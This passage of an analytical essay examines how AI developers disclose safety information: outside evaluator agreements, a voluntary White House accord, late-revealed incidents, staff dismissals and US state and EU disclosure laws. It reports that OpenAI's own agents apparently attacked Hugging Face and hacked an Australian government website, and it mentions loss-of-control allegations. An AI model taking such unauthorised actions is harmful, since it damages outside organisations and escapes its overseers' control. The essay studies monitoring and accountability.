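A careless developer would risk much more by copying the terms in the first column. Its evaluators could learn from ordinary employees how little work went into safety, and the developer could not stop the evaluators from publishing what they concluded. Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

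Both agreements help with the problem of missing evidence. METR can say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and can explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers then at least learn that the company withheld evidence.

Under OpenAI's other agreements, METR will study misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, using models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

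Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents them as a beginning, so the terms could still widen. Narrow access is also imperfect evidence of carelessness, since OpenAI might have more secrets worth protecting, or its lawyers might worry about how a published finding would be used in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company that same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The suit can't explain the original pledge, which came two months earlier, but it gives OpenAI a reason both to appear open and to limit what outsiders can publish.

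Anthropic's arrangement has limits too. Only METR has the highest of the three levels of access. At the lowest level, organisations such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval before they publish. Anthropic chose its evaluators and could presumably end the arrangement. Large banks cannot dismiss the examiners whom regulators place inside them, although Anthropic compares its scheme to that system.

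Exact proof of s is still far off, partly because evaluators may not be able to process everything they can see. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident.

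### An accord that everyone could sign

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord contains four voluntary commitments, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #83*. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to oversee the controls, have an outside party assess them, and appoint a board committee to receive the reports.

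Because the accord is voluntary, companies with very different records could sign it. Two months earlier, Anthropic had the highest grade in the AI Safety Index and xAI had an F. Signing is therefore close to a pooling equilibrium. The later assessments could still be informative, because the amount of access each signatory grants will be easier to compare than the signatures. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord.

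The accord's most important provision may be its plan for the companies to meet regularly and set common standards. Amodei had warned that talks about slowing down could breach competition law without a government waiver. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Signing the accord revealed nothing about the developers, but the accord could help them coordinate if it gives such talks legal protection.

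### What came out late

Some of the most important information about safety in 2026 came from victims, leaks and former employees. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, but OpenAI did not discover until the 20th that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). ITPro describes a wave of further admissions after that breach, including that OpenAI's agents had hacked an Australian government website. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that by October OpenAI was reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying organisations they had affected.

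The delays could mean that OpenAI hid incidents or that it didn't know about them. The second explanation fits the company's later review of old records, and would make the delays evidence of weak monitoring rather than dishonesty. Either way, outsiders who had taken the earlier lack of reports as a good sign were mistaken. A developer that invests more in monitoring will find more incidents, so for a while it can appear less safe than a developer that doesn't check for them.

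Outsiders know least about the systems that developers use internally. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside safety tests of its latest model finished only after many of its own teams had begun using it. Another developer said its tests came before internal use. The institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before that use begins. OpenAI has since tightened its procedures, and by November was monitoring all internal uses in which its frontier models could operate other software.

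OpenAI's stated standards have also risen. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases, the structured arguments used in aviation and nuclear power.

Until recently, companies could also control what evaluators published about unreleased models. When METR (2026) assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it was bound by a confidentiality agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its report. OpenAI may not have changed the findings, since METR said after an earlier evaluation that the company's review had not altered its conclusions. But readers of an approved report cannot tell whether a company would have blocked an unfavourable one.

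METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its assessments, for which it accepts no payment. METR did most of them in partnership with the developer. The exceptions were assessments of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone could download. Outsiders can therefore test an open model without its developer's permission, but they would still need the company's records to learn how much it had invested in safety.

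Employees know more about a developer's safety investment than almost anyone outside the company, but they can lose their jobs for speaking out. In early October OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety and alignment, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. The three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. The former employees warned of a chilling effect. Whichever account is right, staff who fear dismissal may tell embedded evaluators less.

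Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises an essay by David Robinson, who had led OpenAI's work on safety transparency. He argues that the company fixes problems only after they emerge, and that its systems have far less redundancy than nuclear power or aviation. Robinson had better information than most critics, and his essay is hard to dismiss as company promotion. But it is one person's judgement of OpenAI's safety culture and gives no figure to compare with other developers'.

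### What the law makes developers disclose

When disclosure is voluntary, each company chooses what to reveal. Laws in three American states and the European Union limit that choice, though they differ in who receives the information.

| Law | What it exposes | Who sees it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety procedures, and some evidence of dangerous capabilities | The public sees frameworks and summaries; the state receives incident reports and summaries of internal risks | In force since January 2026 |
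| New York's RAISE Act | Similar information | The public and the state | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Possibly safety investment, through audits | Auditors first | Audits start in 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Capability and safety measures | Mainly the EU's AI Office | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |

California's law applies most fully to companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents to it, usually within 15 days. These rules cover two of the largest gaps in voluntary disclosure, but the most sensitive reports go to the state, not to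 rivals or customers.

The law's penalty for false statements also makes a developer's published framework a weak form of tied hands. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. Employee lawsuits and damage to reputation could add to the deterrent, but the fine alone is far below the 0.62 of the prize needed in the earlier, highly decisive race between equals.

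New York's law imposes similar duties and shortens the deadline for reporting a safety incident to 72 hours. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits. These could come closer to measuring safety investment if the auditors examine staffing, budgets and test records. If they only check that a developer has followed its own framework, the developer could pass by writing an undemanding one.

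The EU's rules give officials more access to a developer's technical records. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $65 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. The documents include the computing power used in training, so they reveal capability as well as safety work. But officials must keep trade secrets confidential and, as with any confidential inspection, this gives rivals no reason to become more careful.

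The prospect of regulation already seems to have affected what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or expanded their safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of the frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. Neither California's law nor the EU's requires a developer to tell the public how many people work on safety or what share of its computing power those people use.
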